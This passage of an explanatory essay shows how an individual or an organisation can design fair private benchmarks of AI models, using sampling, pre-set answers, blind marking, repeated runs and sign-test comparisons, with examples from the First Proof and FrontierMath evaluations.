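The calculation assumes that her questions are a fair sample of her work and that she marked them correctly. She can come much closer to meeting both assumptions by making most of the decisions before she sees any output. First Proof is a good example to copy. In that project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published.

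She should take her tasks from work she has already done. If she lists last year's jobs from her notebooks and draws 30 at random, she can't favour the ones she expects the model to fail. Many people instead choose tasks that models have failed. The programmer ezyang, in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, adds a task to his collection only if a leading model has failed it. This works well for checking whether a new prompt fixes an old problem, but it makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two models each solve 80% of his everyday tasks and their failures are unrelated. If he collects only the first model's failures, the second will still solve about 80% of them, and he may switch to a model that is no better.

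First Proof also filters its problems. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had contributors try candidate problems on several public models, which solved none of the ten in the final test. This is reasonable for finding out what stronger systems can do, but it means that nobody can use those ten problems to estimate how often those public models would help a mathematician.

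She should choose a current model, ideally the one she would use at work, and write down its full name, its reasoning effort, its tools and the exact prompt. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gives the settings for each system, such as GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, and allows one attempt per problem with no further interaction. A small choice of wording can ruin an informal trial. In *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, a strong amateur recalls casual games in which two of OpenAI's reasoning models played catastrophically. Both did well when the player later recorded a game against each major model, and the player suspects that asking for "blindfolded" chess had handicapped them the first time.

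She should also settle the correct answers before the test. For the first batch of questions in *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) kept the answers encrypted when they published the questions, so they couldn't change an answer after seeing what the models wrote. In the second batch, another expert checked each human solution before the test. The chemist could ask a colleague to check her answers and then save them in a dated file. She also needs a rule for scoring "I don't know". First Proof's third batch gave wrong answers negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a bad one. If an answer from the model later convinces her that her own was wrong, she should correct it and also recheck some of the answers she marked right.

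When the chemist compares models, she shouldn't know which one wrote which answer. First Proof's editors gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and at least two experts judged each solution. The chemist can have a colleague paste the answers into one document in random order.

She needs to run each task more than once to learn how dependable the model is. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AIs one attempt at each of 68 open mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that in further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all four tries, but two others in only one of three tries each. Someone who had tried either of those two once would probably have seen the model fail.

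### Keeping the record

A trial is much more useful if she keeps every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems in the first batch, it presented the best of a few attempts, selected by people. The answers may be excellent, but a reader can't work out a success rate from them.

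The next model should get the same tasks under the same rules. First Proof (2026) announced in October that GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of ten problems, two more than OpenAI's previous entry. But both the problems and the scoring had changed, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches. A rise from five to seven on different problems could easily be due to chance. If the chemist wants to add harder tasks, she should keep the old ones and report the new ones separately.

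She could also record what she expects. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member tried AI tools on three tasks from his own work, including rebuilding an interactive web page and writing an article. None of the results was good enough to use. He gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of 2026, and predicted when the chance would reach 50%. Dated forecasts make it harder to decide afterwards that an improvement was obvious, or that it doesn't count. He spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, and he points out that three tasks don't represent his whole job.

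In 2024 Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, suggested a simpler record: an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI almost manages, to retry whenever a new model comes out. Such a list is good for noticing new abilities, but it can't be used to estimate a success rate, because every task on it started as a failure.

### Strengths and limits of private tests

*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) is one of the best-known personal benchmarks. Carlini turned his own conversations with models into nearly 100 tests, most of which run the model's code and check the result. They cover tasks he actually wanted done, such as making a Python function faster by rewriting it in C. He used plain prompts because he doesn't want to coax a model into answering well. He says the collection is a benchmark "for me" and doesn't measure general ability.

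Such a test has the advantage of being relevant. It can also show differences that an average hides, which is why *Personalized Benchmarking* (Garbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) argues for rankings based on individual preferences. Another advantage is that no model has seen the tasks in training, but this can be lost. Carlini's tests have been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them. Typing tasks into a chat product can have the same effect if the company trains on conversations. First Proof allowed contributors to try their problems only on services that retained no data. The chemist should check her own settings before she starts.

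Marking takes the most effort. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke tests models on problems he is working on himself, and finds that he can't judge a solution unless he has done the work. First Proof recruited 30 experts to judge 39 solutions. Problems from the chemist's past work are easier to mark because she already knows how they turned out, although a method she didn't try might also have worked. Tasks with a clear right answer are easier still, but if she keeps only those, she will repeat a fault of many public benchmarks.

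### Comparing two models

Someone choosing between two models can give both the same tasks and ignore any on which they tie. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning each remaining task. Under that assumption, the sign test gives the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed, in either direction.

If two models are equally good, the chance that one of them wins all six tasks on which they differ is 2 × (1/64), or 0.03. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to one is 2 × (7/64), or 0.22, because there are six ways to lose one task and one way to lose none. By the usual threshold of 0.05, six wins out of six is evidence of a real difference, but five out of six isn't. A model with one loss needs eight wins to get under the threshold. If the models disagree on a fifth of a user's tasks, she would need to try about 30 tasks to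 get six disagreements.

A result of 0.22 doesn't mean that the models are equal. If she starts with no opinion about how often the first model wins their disagreements, then after five wins out of six, it has a 94% chance of being the better one on tasks like hers. If the two cost the same and switching is easy, she should choose the first. She would want stronger evidence before rebuilding a laboratory's software around it.

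The gap in price can be large. In First Proof's third batch, ProofCouncil, a system that combines GPT-6 Astra with other models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36. Even if ProofCouncil solved every problem that Astra did, the two differed on only two problems, and a sign test gives a p-value of 0.5. It is plausible that the more expensive system is better, but ten problems are too few to establish it.

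Before starting the test, she has to fix the number of tasks, because adding tasks until one model is ahead will produce a "winner" too often. She should also combine repeated runs of each task into a single verdict before counting wins.

Repeated runs can also show that two models with tied overall results differ on particular prompts. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), judges preferred one of two models about half the time on a set of prompts, but repeating the prompts showed that each model was reliably better on a different group of them. A user with that result has reason to keep both models and learn which tasks to give to each.

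### Pooling an organisation's trials

An organisation with many specialists can measure how much a model's performance varies between fields, which no specialist can do alone. The media company Every (2026) is building a personal benchmark for each employee. Its head of evaluations concluded from his own benchmark that a smaller model could handle much of his daily work. Such benchmarks need a common design to support conclusions about the company as a whole.

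The organisation needs a list of its work to draw tasks from. For a national survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, took the ten most important tasks for each worker's occupation from the O*NET database and asked which ones the worker regularly did. An organisation could start from the O*NET lists, correct them with its staff, and have each specialist draw real examples from past records. It should choose the specialists itself, because a call for volunteers will attract people with strong opinions about AI.

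Everyone also has to mark to the same standard. Workers in the study by Mertens and colleagues rated answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant only just good enough to use without edits, 8 as good as an average worker's, and 9 better. The models' answers scored at least 7 on 60% of the tasks, at least 8 on 49.7%, and 9 on 27%. If one department counts a 7 as a success and another requires a 9, they will report very different success rates for equally good work. Having specialists in neighbouring fields re-mark some of each other's answers would reveal such differences in standards.

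Suppose 20 specialists each test a model on ten tasks, and it averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between specialists. With only ten tasks each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points. Because variances add, the standard deviation of the specialists' true success rates is about √(20² − 15²), or 13 points. If the specialists are a random sample of the organisation's work, the standard error of the average is 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. If one specialist tested all 200 tasks instead, the standard error would be about 14 points.

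The chemist can now start from her own organisation's results, which have a mean of 60% and a spread of 13 points. Two right answers out of ten lower her estimate to about 43%, as before, but this time she didn't have to guess the spread.
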